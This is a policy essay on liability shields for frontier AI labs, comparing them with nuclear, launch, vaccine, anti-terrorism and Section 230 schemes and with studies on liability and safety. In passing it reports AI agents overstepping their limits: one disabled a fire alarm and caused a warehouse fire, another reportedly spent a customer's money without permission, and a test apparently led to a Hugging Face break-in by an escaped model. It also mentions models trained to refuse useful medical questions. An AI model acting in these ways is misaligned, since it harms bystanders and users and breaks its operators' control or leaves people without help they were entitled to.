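The best evidence on auditor independence comes from another industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from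 a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. But it suggests that banning payment for a favourable result is not enough, since a client can still reward a friendly auditor by hiring it again.

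The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. Verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, disclose their funding and accept that officials could order a fresh assessment at any time. Officials could also revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But each lab would still choose its own verifier. Anthropic's draft federal bill is similar, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and would let labs pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the outcome. Under the Gujarat approach, the Commerce Department would collect the fees and assign verifiers at random. This would be fairly easy with only a handful of frontier labs, although there may be too few qualified verifiers at first for random assignment to make much difference.

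A verifier's carelessness matters more if its approval protects the lab in court, because the approval could then end a victim's case. Without that protection, a careless approval still misleads regulators and the public, but a victim can hire an expert and prove that the lab was negligent.

### A full defence, or only evidence?

Courts ordinarily treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence that a company was careful, but a jury can still decide that reasonable care required more. The RISE Act and SB 3444 would replace this rule with a full defence for labs that met the bills' conditions. A presumption of reasonable care lies between the two. Amodei would keep the ordinary rule, since he thinks compliance alone should not protect a company.

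A full defence lets labs know before an accident whether they will be liable, which is what they most want. It also makes the written standard a ceiling on safety spending, which does little damage only if the standard is excellent and kept up to date.

Treating compliance as evidence avoids a fixed ceiling on precautions, but it may help less than its supporters hope. In the earlier example, going from basic to thorough precautions costs the lab $70 million a year and saves it up to $100 million in expected damages. If a certificate for basic precautions led juries to find the lab careless less than 70% of the time, the lab would save money by stopping at basic precautions. Judges who admit such certificates would need to let victims show the jury what the certifier did not test.

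Even if a law offered a full defence, the parties could still argue in court about whether it applied. Under SB 3444, they could dispute whether the lab had followed its protocol, whether a new model was materially different from the last one, and whether the harm had reached $1 billion. The victims would need internal documents to answer the first two questions, so the lab might face much of the expense it hoped to avoid. A certificate from an outside body would be simpler to check, but only if courts refused to examine whether it should have been issued. The lab would then be protected even by a certificate it did not deserve.

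Legislators could limit this problem by shielding a lab only from claims over risks that a certifier had examined. SB 813 would have required its private bodies to plan for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but the early bill's defence covered personal injury and property damage in general. Proof that a model will not help anyone make nerve gas is very little evidence about whether it would switch off a fire alarm.

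## What did other industries give in return for legal protection?

Congress has shielded several industries from lawsuits, and has usually asked for more in return than the documents that SB 3444 and the RISE Act would require. Owners of nuclear reactors insure one another. Rocket companies need a licence and enough insurance for a serious crash, vaccine makers pay a tax on every dose, and sellers of anti-terrorism products submit them to the government for review. Websites have had broad protection since 1996 without giving anything in return.

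### Nuclear power: every reactor owner pays

In the 1950s, the usual argument in Congress was that utilities and reactor suppliers would not enter the nuclear business without a limit on their liability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The 1957 Act set one. At first, each plant bought $60 million of private insurance and the government covered further losses up to $500 million, according to EBSCO. In 1975, Congress passed *Public Law 94-197* to phase out the government's share, and the industry's own money has replaced it for large reactors.

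A reactor owner now has to carry insurance as a condition of its licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The owner buys $500 million of cover for each site, the most that private insurers will sell. It also agrees to help pay for an accident at any other large reactor in the country.

Suppose a plant with one reactor releases radiation that does $40 billion (an invented figure) of damage to the public, and the furniture maker's workshop is a few miles away.

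| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Private insurers | $500 million | $0.5 billion |
| Industry pool | Owners of 95 reactors, $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% | The same owners, $7.9 million for each reactor | $0.75 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Everything else | Whoever Congress decides | $23.7 billion | $40 billion |

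After the accident, the owner of the failed reactor contributes $165.9 million, or 0.4% of the damage the reactor caused. The owner of a faultless reactor elsewhere in the country contributes the same amount. Before the accident, the failed reactor's owner paid about $1.1 million a year for site insurance, the 2025 average in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. In Shavell's model, sums this small would do little to make an owner careful. The scheme relies mostly on the regulator and the owner's fear of losing an expensive reactor to encourage care, although the pool also gives each owner a reason to care how the others run their reactors.

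Victims would wait for much of the money. No owner has to contribute more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the pool would take over six years. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code lets the Commission ask Congress for an advance, which the owners would repay with interest. Once a federal court finds that claims may exceed the limit, any payments beyond the first 15% of that limit, about $2.4 billion, need its approval. The court's plan for sharing out the rest must set money aside for illnesses that appear later.

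No fund covers the last $23.7 billion. The president must send Congress at least one plan for full compensation within 90 days of the court's finding. The Act then commits Congress to take whatever action it decides is necessary, which may include taxing reactor owners.

If the court divided the $16.3 billion evenly, the furniture maker would collect about $4.1 million of her $10 million and hope that Congress provided the rest. Her own insurer would pay nothing, because American property policies exclude nuclear accidents. But her case would be much easier to win than a negligence suit against an AI lab, because after a severe release the owner has to give up most of its legal defences, including the argument that it was not at fault. She would only have to prove that the release caused her losses.

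No accident has yet required money from the industry pool. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Their adjusters quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return whatever they did not spend, which some families did. But the last of the lawsuits did not end until 2003.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. For a similar accident involving three reactors at one American site, the Congressional Research Service puts the liability limit at $47.8 billion. Critics therefore call the Price-Anderson Act a subsidy, since owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents. Supporters answer that it gives victims a secure source of money, which an ordinary lawsuit against a bankrupt utility might not.

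Several writers want something similar for AI. Trout (2024) proposes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that developers of frontier models bear limited, strict and exclusive liability for catastrophes, with compulsory insurance. "Exclusive" means victims could not sue anyone else. *Government Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also uses the Act as a model, as does a proposal for a federal backstop in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

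The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has published a model bill that would also make frontier developers strictly liable. But it would leave negligence and product liability claims in place, and would void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer. The group argues that few other industries could cause a catastrophe while facing so little accountability. Under both its bill and Trout's proposal, victims would not have to prove carelessness, but it is harder to decide what, if anything, labs should get in exchange.

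### Rocket launches: insurance against a calculated loss

Under two treaties, a country that conducts a launch is liable if the rocket damages another country, so the federal government could be liable for private launches. Partly for that reason, Congress set up a scheme in 1988 to share the risk with launch companies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) explains. Congress also wanted to help the American launch industry develop, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches.

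Before a launch, the FAA works out the "maximum probable loss". Under federal regulations in the eCFR, this includes any loss from injury or damage to outsiders that has at least a one in ten million chance of happening. The company then buys insurance for that amount or sets the money aside. The law caps the required cover for outsiders' claims at $500 million or the most that insurers will sell at a reasonable price, whichever is less.

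If claims exceed the insurance, the government may pay the excess up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or about $4 billion today. Congress must first provide the money, as PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements* (2026) notes, and *Title 51* of the U.S. Code rules out payment for a company's wilful misconduct. Whoever is legally liable is responsible for any claims above the government's limit. Congress has kept the arrangement temporary, and the current extension runs until September 2028, according to SpaceNews.

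*Commercial Space Launches*, an older GAO review, found that the FAA required about $99 million of insurance on average, while insurers were generally willing to cover up to $500 million. If a rocket with average cover did $1 billion of damage to a town, the insurer would pay $99 million and the company would seek the other $901 million from taxpayers. Private insurers could have covered $401 million of that.

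In return, a launch company accepts a safety review and the risk of losing its licence. The FAA can also fine it, and in 2024 proposed penalties of $633,009 against SpaceX over two launches. The company, its customers and its contractors must promise not to sue one another, according to the FAA's *Financial Responsibility* page. They cannot waive the claims of people on the ground.

LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on California's AI policy, favours a similar division. It would let developers, intermediaries and users allocate most liability by contract, except for harm to third parties. Under such a rule, the lab and the warehouse company could agree on who pays for the fire, but the furniture maker could still sue.

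Launch law is a better fit for dangerous AI tests than for products that millions of people use. A test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in has a planned start, a known operator and containment that an inspector could check beforehand. But the potential losses are harder to calculate, because the FAA can estimate where debris might land, while nobody can yet say which losses from an escaped model have a one in ten million chance of happening.

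### Vaccines: a tax and a list of injuries

By the mid-1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines had driven some manufacturers out of the market, and the rest had raised their prices. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) describes the program's history and current problems. An injured person files a petition with a federal court in Washington, where one of eight judicial officers called special masters decides it. The defendant is the government, not the manufacturer.

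Petitioners do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. An official table lists 14 kinds of injury for 16 types of vaccine, along with the period in which symptoms must begin. If the petitioner's injury matches the table, the special master normally presumes that the vaccine caused it. For any other injury, the petitioner must prove the link with medical evidence. The programme usually pays the petitioner's lawyer even if the petition fails.

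The money comes from an excise tax on each dose. The trust fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025, and that year it earned more in interest than it collected in tax. By August 2026 the programme had decided 26,670 petitions and found almost exactly half of them compensable, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). It had paid out about $5.7 billion, of which $5.0 billion (89%) went to petitioners and the rest to lawyers. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money in ordinary tort cases. The 89% leaves out the government's running costs, so this comparison makes the programme look slightly better than it is.

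Vaccine manufacturers gave up relatively little. They need approval from the Food and Drug Administration anyway, and the tax that funds compensation does not rise if one company's vaccine injures more people than a rival's. A petitioner can reject the programme's award and sue, but the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the 1986 Act bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective. Because the tax gives companies no incentive to design safer vaccines, the scheme depends on regulators to keep dangerous ones off the market.

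A compensation fund's rules can matter as much as its existence. In 2005 Congress gave manufacturers immunity for vaccines and drugs used in public health emergencies, and set up a separate fund for people injured by these products. Health department staff decide claims without a judge, the fund does not pay for lawyers, and most of the emergencies have no table of injuries. By March 2026 the staff had decided 7,423 claims, most of them about COVID-19 vaccines, and found 135 eligible for compensation, which is less than 2%, compared with about half in the older programme. The two groups of claims differ, but KFF attributes the gap largely to the programmes' rules.

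An injury table like the one for vaccines could work for common, recognisable AI injuries, such as an agent spending a customer's money without permission, as OpenAI's Operator reportedly did. But officials could not list in advance the injuries from a model that does something new, and updates may be slow, since the vaccine table's last major revision was in 2017. The vaccine programme was also meant to keep manufacturers from leaving the market, but the leading AI labs are racing to release models.

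### The SAFETY Act: officials review each product

After the September 11 attacks, Congress worried that companies would not sell bomb detectors and similar products if liability for a single missed bomb could ruin them. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets companies apply to the Department of Homeland Security for either of two levels of legal protection.

The first, "designation", caps the company's liability for a terrorist attack at the amount of insurance that the Department of Homeland Security requires it to buy. If the department required $100 million of insurance for a scanner, and the scanner missed a bomb that did $1 billion of damage, victims could collect at most $100 million from the scanner's maker. Victims cannot get punitive damages, and courts reduce their compensation by any amount they receive from other sources, such as their own insurance. The department's *Benefits To Your Company*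 says that designations typically last five years.

The second level, "certification", adds a presumption that the company has the complete defence available to government contractors. To get it, the company must analyse its product's hazards and give the department the results. Officials then review whether the product will work as intended and is safe for that use. Under the U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), victims can overcome the presumption only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in what the company told the department. A maker that designed its scanner carelessly but described it honestly could therefore owe nothing, and the law provides no fund to pay the victims instead. No court had tested these protections when Inside Government Contracts' *SAFETY Act Certification* discussed them, so it is uncertain how far courts would uphold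 them.

The SAFETY Act is the existing scheme most similar to the certificate that Ball proposed in 2025, since both offer protection against lawsuits over somebody else's crime in return for outside review. But under the SAFETY Act, officials make the decision, not a private body. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that private certification creates a conflict of interest and recommends compulsory insurance instead.

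Frontier labs would also do badly on the Act's own criteria. A lab could easily show that it faces extraordinarily large or unquantifiable liability, which officials must consider. But officials must also consider whether the company would probably keep the product off the market without protection, and the labs already sell their models without it. The Act covers products designed to prevent attacks or limit the damage. If a terrorist used a general-purpose model to make a pathogen, the lab would be more like a chemical supplier than like the company whose detector missed the pathogen. The precedent better fits a specialised model that helps hospitals or power companies find flaws in their software before terrorists do.

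### Section 230: protection without conditions

Two court decisions prompted Section 230. In 1991 a federal judge held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a defamatory item that it had not reviewed. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, a rival service, as the publisher of a user's post, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. An online service could therefore increase its legal risk by trying to remove harmful material.

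In 1996 Congress removed the risk that moderating would make a website liable, by protecting websites whether or not they moderate. That risk resembles Ball's worry that labs create evidence against themselves when they look for dangers. Congress did not require websites to moderate in return, so a website that removes nothing gets the same protection. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the protection applied even after a victim had told America Online about defamatory posts.

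The victim can sue the person who wrote the post, if she can find them and they have any money. No agency licenses websites, and Congress set up no compensation fund. Section 230 has exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking. Apart from these, it comes closest of the five laws to the "blank check" that Bessent told Congress to refuse.

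Ball cites the internet as one precedent for a misuse shield, while Abraham and Sharkey reject Section 230 as a model for AI. Sam Altman also told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that Section 230 was not the right framework, and he did not claim its protection for OpenAI. Whether or not the section covers chatbot replies, it is a better precedent for companies that only host other people's models than for the labs that train them.

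### Could these bargains work for AI labs?

| Scheme | Can a regulator refuse permission to operate? | Can anyone count and trace the harm? | Does the protected company control the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes | Mostly, because the release comes from one site | Largely |
| Rocket launches | Yes | Yes, and officials estimate it beforehand | Largely |
| Vaccines | Yes, by refusing approval | Usually for listed injuries, with more difficulty for others | Partly, since a well-made vaccine can still have side effects |
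| SAFETY Act | No, but it can refuse protection | Usually, after an attack | Partly, since the attacker also decides what happens |
| Section 230 | No | Often, from the post itself | Partly, since it can remove posts but does not write them |
| Frontier AI | No federal licence exists | Sometimes, if the logs are good | Largely for its own tests, less for customers, and hardly at all for models that people download |

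The most serious practical problem is that AI labs do not need a federal licence to train models. Reactor owners and launch companies buy insurance because they cannot operate without it, but no federal agency can stop an uninsured lab from training a model. Congress could create a licence for labs, and Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would go some way towards one, but it would be better to do this before limiting labs' liability.

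Congress could set a liability limit for AI without forecasting the worst accident, as it did for nuclear power, where the limit depends on how much coverage insurers will sell and how many reactors there are. If the six companies that signed the September accord shared a pool as large as the reactor owners', including the surcharge, each would owe about $2.6 billion after a catastrophe. Insurers would find the first layer harder to price, because a new model may behave quite differently from the last one, while nuclear insurers have decades of records from similar plants. Gabriel Weil and a co-author argue in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) that traditional insurance cannot handle the extreme risks of frontier AI.

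Harm from AI would also often be harder to trace than harm from a reactor meltdown, where the source is obvious. The victims of a cyberattack may never learn which lab's model the attackers used, and ordinary tort law would then often leave them with nothing. A pool could still pay them if they could show that some member's model was responsible.

The strongest reason to be wary of all five precedents is that AI labs can often reduce the risk themselves. LawAI argues that AI companies are often best placed to find cost-effective ways to do this, and that liability leaves the choice of precautions to them. A vaccine maker may be unable to prevent a rare reaction without giving up the vaccine, so it is reasonable to spread the cost through a tax. A lab can often add another test, limit what an agent can reach or delay a release. It would have less financial reason to take these precautions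 if a flat tax or an equal share of a pool replaced its liability.

Copying the nuclear scheme too literally would also make the wrong company liable. Under Price-Anderson, the reactor's owner bears all liability to the public, even if the fault lay in equipment somebody else designed. In the warehouse case, the company operating the equipment has $3 million, and the lab is its supplier. The furniture maker would have a claim against the operator, which could not pay her unless the law also made it buy insurance. The lab, which never tested its model on fire alarms, would owe her nothing. Trout avoids this by placing the liability on the developer.

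## What happened to safety and innovation where liability was reduced?

Economists have measured the effects of shielding the makers of old planes from liability, capping damages against doctors, and exposing implant makers' suppliers to lawsuits. Plane accidents fell after manufacturers gained protection, but injuries to hospital patients seem to have risen after damages were capped. None of these studies concerns AI, so the relevance of each one depends on how similar its setting is to that of AI labs.

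### Old planes and the people who fly them

By 1994 Cessna had stopped making small planes and its rival Piper had gone bankrupt. Both had been selling planes since 1927, and a manufacturer could be sued over any plane it had ever built. Thousands from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' product liability for most planes with fewer than 20 seats once they were more than 18 years old. About 70% of the fleet was already that old.

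Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this age limit to study how owners and pilots behave when they can no longer sue. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. It is usually hard to measure because a change in liability affects both manufacturers' designs and customers' habits. Here, the manufacturers had designed the planes decades earlier, so any change in accidents had to come from the owners and pilots.

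In a 2008 draft, Helland and Tabarrok sampled 20,000 planes from the more than 210,000 on the federal register between 1982 and 2003. They compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after the law, allowing for each plane's model, age and year of manufacture. A plane had roughly a 0.74% chance of an accident each year. That chance fell by about 11% once the manufacturer was no longer liable, or one fewer accident a year for every 1,200 planes. Tabarrok gives the published estimate of the fall as 13.6% in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

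Planes that turned 18 in the years after the law showed a similar fall. The effect disappeared when Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis as if Congress had acted in 1987. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old planes with 19-year-old ones suggests a fall of about 15%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

Owners retired old planes sooner. Pilots flew less at night, filed more flight plans and wore seat belts more often. The evidence on these habits is weaker than the evidence on accidents, because the data on flying hours cover only two years after the law, and the records of seat belts and inspections come only from planes that had accidents. Part of the improvement came from people flying less, which is a loss to anyone who wanted to fly. Helland and Tabarrok also could not estimate what the extra precautions cost. Still, pilots' associations had lobbied hard for the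 law, even though it took away their members' right to sue, because they feared manufacturers would leave the market.

The study cannot show whether immunity makes manufacturers careless, because a company designing a plane in 1995 still faced 18 years of liability for it. The 1994 law therefore had almost no effect on manufacturers' decisions about design and testing. A shield for AI labs would usually apply from the day a model was released, so it would affect how labs design and test their models.

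The law also has exceptions for manufacturers that knowingly misled the aviation regulator and for claims by people who were not aboard the aircraft, according to AVweb's *GARA*. If a 40-year-old Cessna had crashed into the furniture maker's workshop, she could still have sued Cessna.

Heavy liability may also have made flying more dangerous by making new planes expensive. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and conclude that this cut sales of new planes by 90%. The fleet grew older, which they estimate raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to home-built planes, which crash more often. The finding matters for AI only if liability would keep customers on older, more dangerous models. That could happen, but a new model can also be more dangerous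 than the one it replaces because it can do more.

### Damages caps and injured patients

Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped what patients could win for pain and suffering in malpractice cases. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose in states that adopted caps. The study compared the five states with 26 others, using hospital records from 1999 to 2010 and 22 measures of patient safety.

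*The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022), which argues for raising or abolishing California's cap, cites a 2020 draft of Zabinski and Black's study that put the effect at a 16% increase. Malpractice payments per doctor fell by 31%. Zabinski and Black found no matching rise in deaths.

Only five states changed their laws, all within about two years, so something else that happened in those states could be responsible. Zabinski and Black acknowledge this, and also that the billing records they use to infer injuries miss some of them. The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, reviewing an earlier draft in Jotwell, adds that the result is surprising because careless doctors pay so little of the cost of their mistakes that capping part of it should not change much. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue. Of those who sue with a good claim, one in six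 receives nothing, and insurers rarely raise a doctor's premium after a successful claim.

But the injuries rose gradually after the caps, as one would expect if hospitals slowly devoted less money and attention to safety. That might explain why studies of the first year or two after a cap missed the effect. Ball worries that lawsuits discourage companies from looking for their own faults, and many experts similarly believe that malpractice suits lead doctors to hide mistakes that others could learn from. If that were the main effect of liability, hospitals should have become safer after the caps.

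Most other researchers have not found that caps harm patients. According to Needleman, a 2020 review of 37 studies by Mello and colleagues concluded that most show no significant link between malpractice liability and the quality of care. He replies that many of the studies were too small to detect a link, and that all but one of the studies on tort reform had estimates consistent with worse care under lower liability. In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) review more than 100 findings and conclude that caps on pain and suffering reduce spending without generally harming patients. They list Zabinski and Black's result among the exceptions, along with a 2012 study that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from caps, paid for their review. Taken together, the evidence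 suggests that caps probably make hospitals slightly less safe or have no effect.

Other changes to malpractice law may matter more than the size of awards. When states limited joint and several liability, care at childbirth seems to have improved. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six results showing improvement, three showing no effect and none showing harm. A plausible reason is that a careless doctor could no longer rely on a richer hospital to pay the whole award. This gives some support to Amodei's suggestion of dividing fault between labs and deployers, although dividing fault would do little for deterrence if the deployer could not pay its share.

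In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena estimate from damages caps and similar reforms that the liability system improves care modestly at most. They also examined changes in the legal standard for doctors' care. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that higher standards reduced injuries to mothers and preventable complications in areas where care had been poor, but had no detectable effect where it was already good. If AI labs respond in the same way, the standard a safe harbour sets could affect safety more than the amount of liability it removes.

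### Doctors whom soldiers cannot sue

The study closest to a test of blanket immunity covers US military health care. Active-duty service members treated by military doctors on a base cannot sue the doctors or the government for malpractice. Their dependants can sue over care on the same base, and everyone can sue over care at a civilian hospital.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to estimate how much care doctors provide only because they fear lawsuits. Suppose soldiers receive less care than dependants in military hospitals, but about as much in civilian hospitals. Differences between the two groups of patients or the two types of hospital cannot explain that pattern, so immunity probably does. They also studied military hospital closures, which pushed some soldiers who lived nearby into civilian hospitals, where they could sue. Their online appendix lists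 15 military hospitals that closed between 2003 and 2013.

Two methods of estimating the effect suggest that doctors' immunity from lawsuits reduces spending on hospital patients by about 5%. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients in deaths or unplanned returns to hospital.

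This is the best evidence in favour of immunity, but it is less conclusive about safety than about spending. Among these patients, 0.47% died within 90 days and about 1.5% suffered a safety incident. If immunity had increased safety incidents by 16%, the figure for caps, there would have been only one more for every 400 or so hospital stays. Frakes and Gruber do not regard their evidence on outcomes as decisive. Service members are healthier than most patients, and military doctors more often earn a salary than a fee for each test. These doctors also treat dependants who can sue, so careful habits learned under the threat of lawsuits may have protected service members too.

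The two medical studies don't necessarily conflict. The threat of lawsuits could lead doctors to order many useless tests and also to prevent a few injuries, in which case removing the threat would save money and do some harm.

The finding about unnecessary tests applies poorly to AI labs. When a doctor orders an extra scan to avoid lawsuits, the patient's insurer or the government pays for it. A lab pays for its own testing and loses sales while it waits for the results, so it has much less reason to test too much. The closer equivalent of defensive medicine is a lab that trains its model to refuse useful medical questions, because this hurts the people who wanted answers more than it hurts the lab.

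### DuPont and the jaw implants

A liability shield might still be worthwhile if it led to enough valuable inventions. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines an industry where the threat of lawsuits apparently stopped many valuable inventions. Chemical companies such as DuPont sold polymers and silicone to the makers of medical implants and to many other industries. These companies warned implant makers that suppliers were not responsible for determining whether an implant was safe.

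In the late 1980s, widespread problems appeared with jaw implants and silicone breast implants. Vitek, the leading maker of the jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990, and many patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Silicone suppliers faced many similar lawsuits after a leading maker of breast implants went bankrupt. More and more suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers, including those whose products were not involved in the lawsuits.

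In a 2019 draft, Galasso and Luo compared US patents for implants with those for other medical devices, using all successful applications filed between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose makers had obvious reasons to stop inventing. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This suggests that implant patents fell because materials were scarce rather than because patients lost interest in implants. The suppliers' own research did not suffer, and even DuPont patented as many polymers as one would otherwise have expected.

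Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. Their estimate does not subtract the harm from injuries that some of those devices would have caused, and patents are only a rough measure of useful inventions.

Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in 1998 to bring the suppliers back. It protects companies that supply materials for implants, as long as they don't help design or make the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later. Galasso and Luo offer this only as an illustration, because they did not separate the law's effect from other changes in those years.

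This is the closest parallel to a lab whose model goes into other companies' products. Like DuPont, the lab supplies one general-purpose input to many industries and has far more money than most of its customers. Galasso and Luo expect such a supplier to abandon a market when the harm is hard to predict and many of its customers are small enough to go bankrupt. They name AI and robotics as natural places for this to happen. The warehouse company, with its $3 million, is in Vitek's position. A lab that feared paying for its customers' mistakes could stop licensing its model for warehouses or hospitals. It would lose some sales, but a start-up whose product was built entirely on the model might have to close. The risk to these customers is a more persuasive reason to protect labs than the claim that liability would stop the labs' own research, since DuPont's research continued.

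But DuPont sold a plain material, and Vitek decided how to turn it into a jaw implant. An AI lab trains its model to behave in particular ways, and in the warehouse case that behaviour caused the fire. Under a law like the 1998 Act, a court might well treat the lab as a designer and refuse to protect it. The maker of the computer chips would be a better match for DuPont. The lab can also study how its model behaves in a warehouse before licensing it for one, and can monitor it afterwards if it runs on the lab's own servers. DuPont could do neither with a polymer once it was in somebody's jaw.

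### When liability encourages invention

The implant study describes a sudden shock to suppliers, and other research on liability and innovation is less discouraging. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) followed leading medical device companies through product liability lawsuits. The companies that patients sued introduced fewer new products, as did others selling the same kind of device. The effect did not spread to other kinds of device, and the companies did not patent less. Lawsuits therefore seem to have kept some products off the market without reducing research. Whether that was good depends on how safe those products would have been.

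Two earlier studies suggest that liability can increase innovation. According to Galasso and Luo's 2019 draft, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s also spent relatively more on research. This is only a correlation, and companies with risky new products may both need more insurance and do more research. Galasso and Luo's 2017 study found that medical device patenting fell significantly, on average, after states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. Their explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits will buy devices that prevent injuries, which gives companies a reason to invent them.

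Something similar could happen with AI. A hospital or warehouse company that can be sued will pay for tools that monitor an agent or stop it from touching alarms, and a lab that can be sued has a reason to develop them. Immunity might therefore lead to more AI products but fewer inventions that make AI safer. Counting patents or new models would not distinguish the two, so anyone claiming that a liability shield had helped innovation would need to show which kind had grown.

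### Who else could prevent the harm?

Pilots can do a great deal to prevent a crash, while a patient under anaesthetic can do nothing about a surgeon's mistake. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between the aviation study's results and Zabinski and Black's. A pilot who loses the right to sue has another reason to be careful, whereas taking away part of a patient's right to sue mainly reduces the pressure on the hospital.

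People who use or encounter AI can be in either position. A licensed engineer who asks a model about battery temperatures can check the answer, much as a pilot can check the weather. The aviation study therefore gives some support to the RISE Act, which leaves the professional liable and protects the developer. However, a pilot may die from their own mistake, while the engineer's mistake may burn down somebody else's building. The furniture maker had no control over the agent and didn't know it existed, so there are no extra precautions she could take if she cannot sue the lab.

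### What remained after the lawsuits

Each of these industries still faced other constraints after its liability was reduced. The Federal Aviation Administration still required regular inspections of planes. Helland and Tabarrok warn that their result may not apply elsewhere, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have plenty of information about safety. Engstrom points out that doctors have moral and professional reasons to avoid harming patients even if nobody sues.

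AI labs have some comparable reasons to be careful, including their reputations and the conscience of their staff. But they have no federal licence to lose, and outsiders know much less about how an AI agent might fail than pilots know about a Cessna. A liability shield would therefore remove a larger part of the pressure on labs to be careful than the 1994 law removed from plane makers.

The benefit of a liability shield also depends on how reliably lawsuits hold the company at fault responsible. Limiting lawsuits reduces safety less than the accident model suggests when most careless people are not held liable anyway, as in medicine, or when the defendant is a supplier like DuPont that did not design the product.

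A claim against Anthropic over a badly supervised Manus agent would resemble the claims against DuPont. A claim over the Hugging Face break-in would concern OpenAI's own test, so it would be much more likely to target the company responsible. The implant evidence supports protecting labs from the first kind of claim but gives little reason to protect them from the second.

### Old models and rare accidents

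An age limit on liability, like the one for planes, would suit AI models that people download better than models that a lab runs on its own servers. A developer cannot take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, just as Cessna could not take back a plane it had sold in 1950. Ending the developer's liability for such a model after some years would encourage users to take care and would have little effect on the finished design. A lab can repair or switch off an old model on its own servers at any time, so the reason for the limit does not apply.

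The effect of such a law would be harder to measure in AI than in aviation or medicine. Helland and Tabarrok's data include 1,778 aviation accidents for 1993 alone, enough to detect a change of 11%. Small AI failures, such as unauthorised purchases or deleted files, may be common enough for similar studies if companies have to report them.

The accidents covered by a bill like SB 3444 are much rarer. In the earlier worked example, thorough precautions cut a lab's chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% a year to 0.2%. With six such labs, an accident would happen on average about every 17 years with basic precautions and every 83 years with thorough ones. A legislature that passed a shield and saw no disaster in the next ten years would have learned almost nothing about whether the labs had become less careful.

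## Can lawsuits deter a catastrophe that no company could pay for?

A leading lab could now pay for the $10 billion accident in the earlier example. Bessent's claim that liability is the best guarantee of safety is harder to defend when a disaster costs more than the lab is worth, or when no court survives to hear the case.

### How much does a lab have to lose?

Anthropic went public in late 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Its shareholders could lose all of that, so damages can threaten them with a much larger loss than they could a start-up's shareholders. In September, Amodei feared that AI agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Paying for a $300 billion accident would cost Anthropic about a fifth of its value, enough to worry its shareholders.

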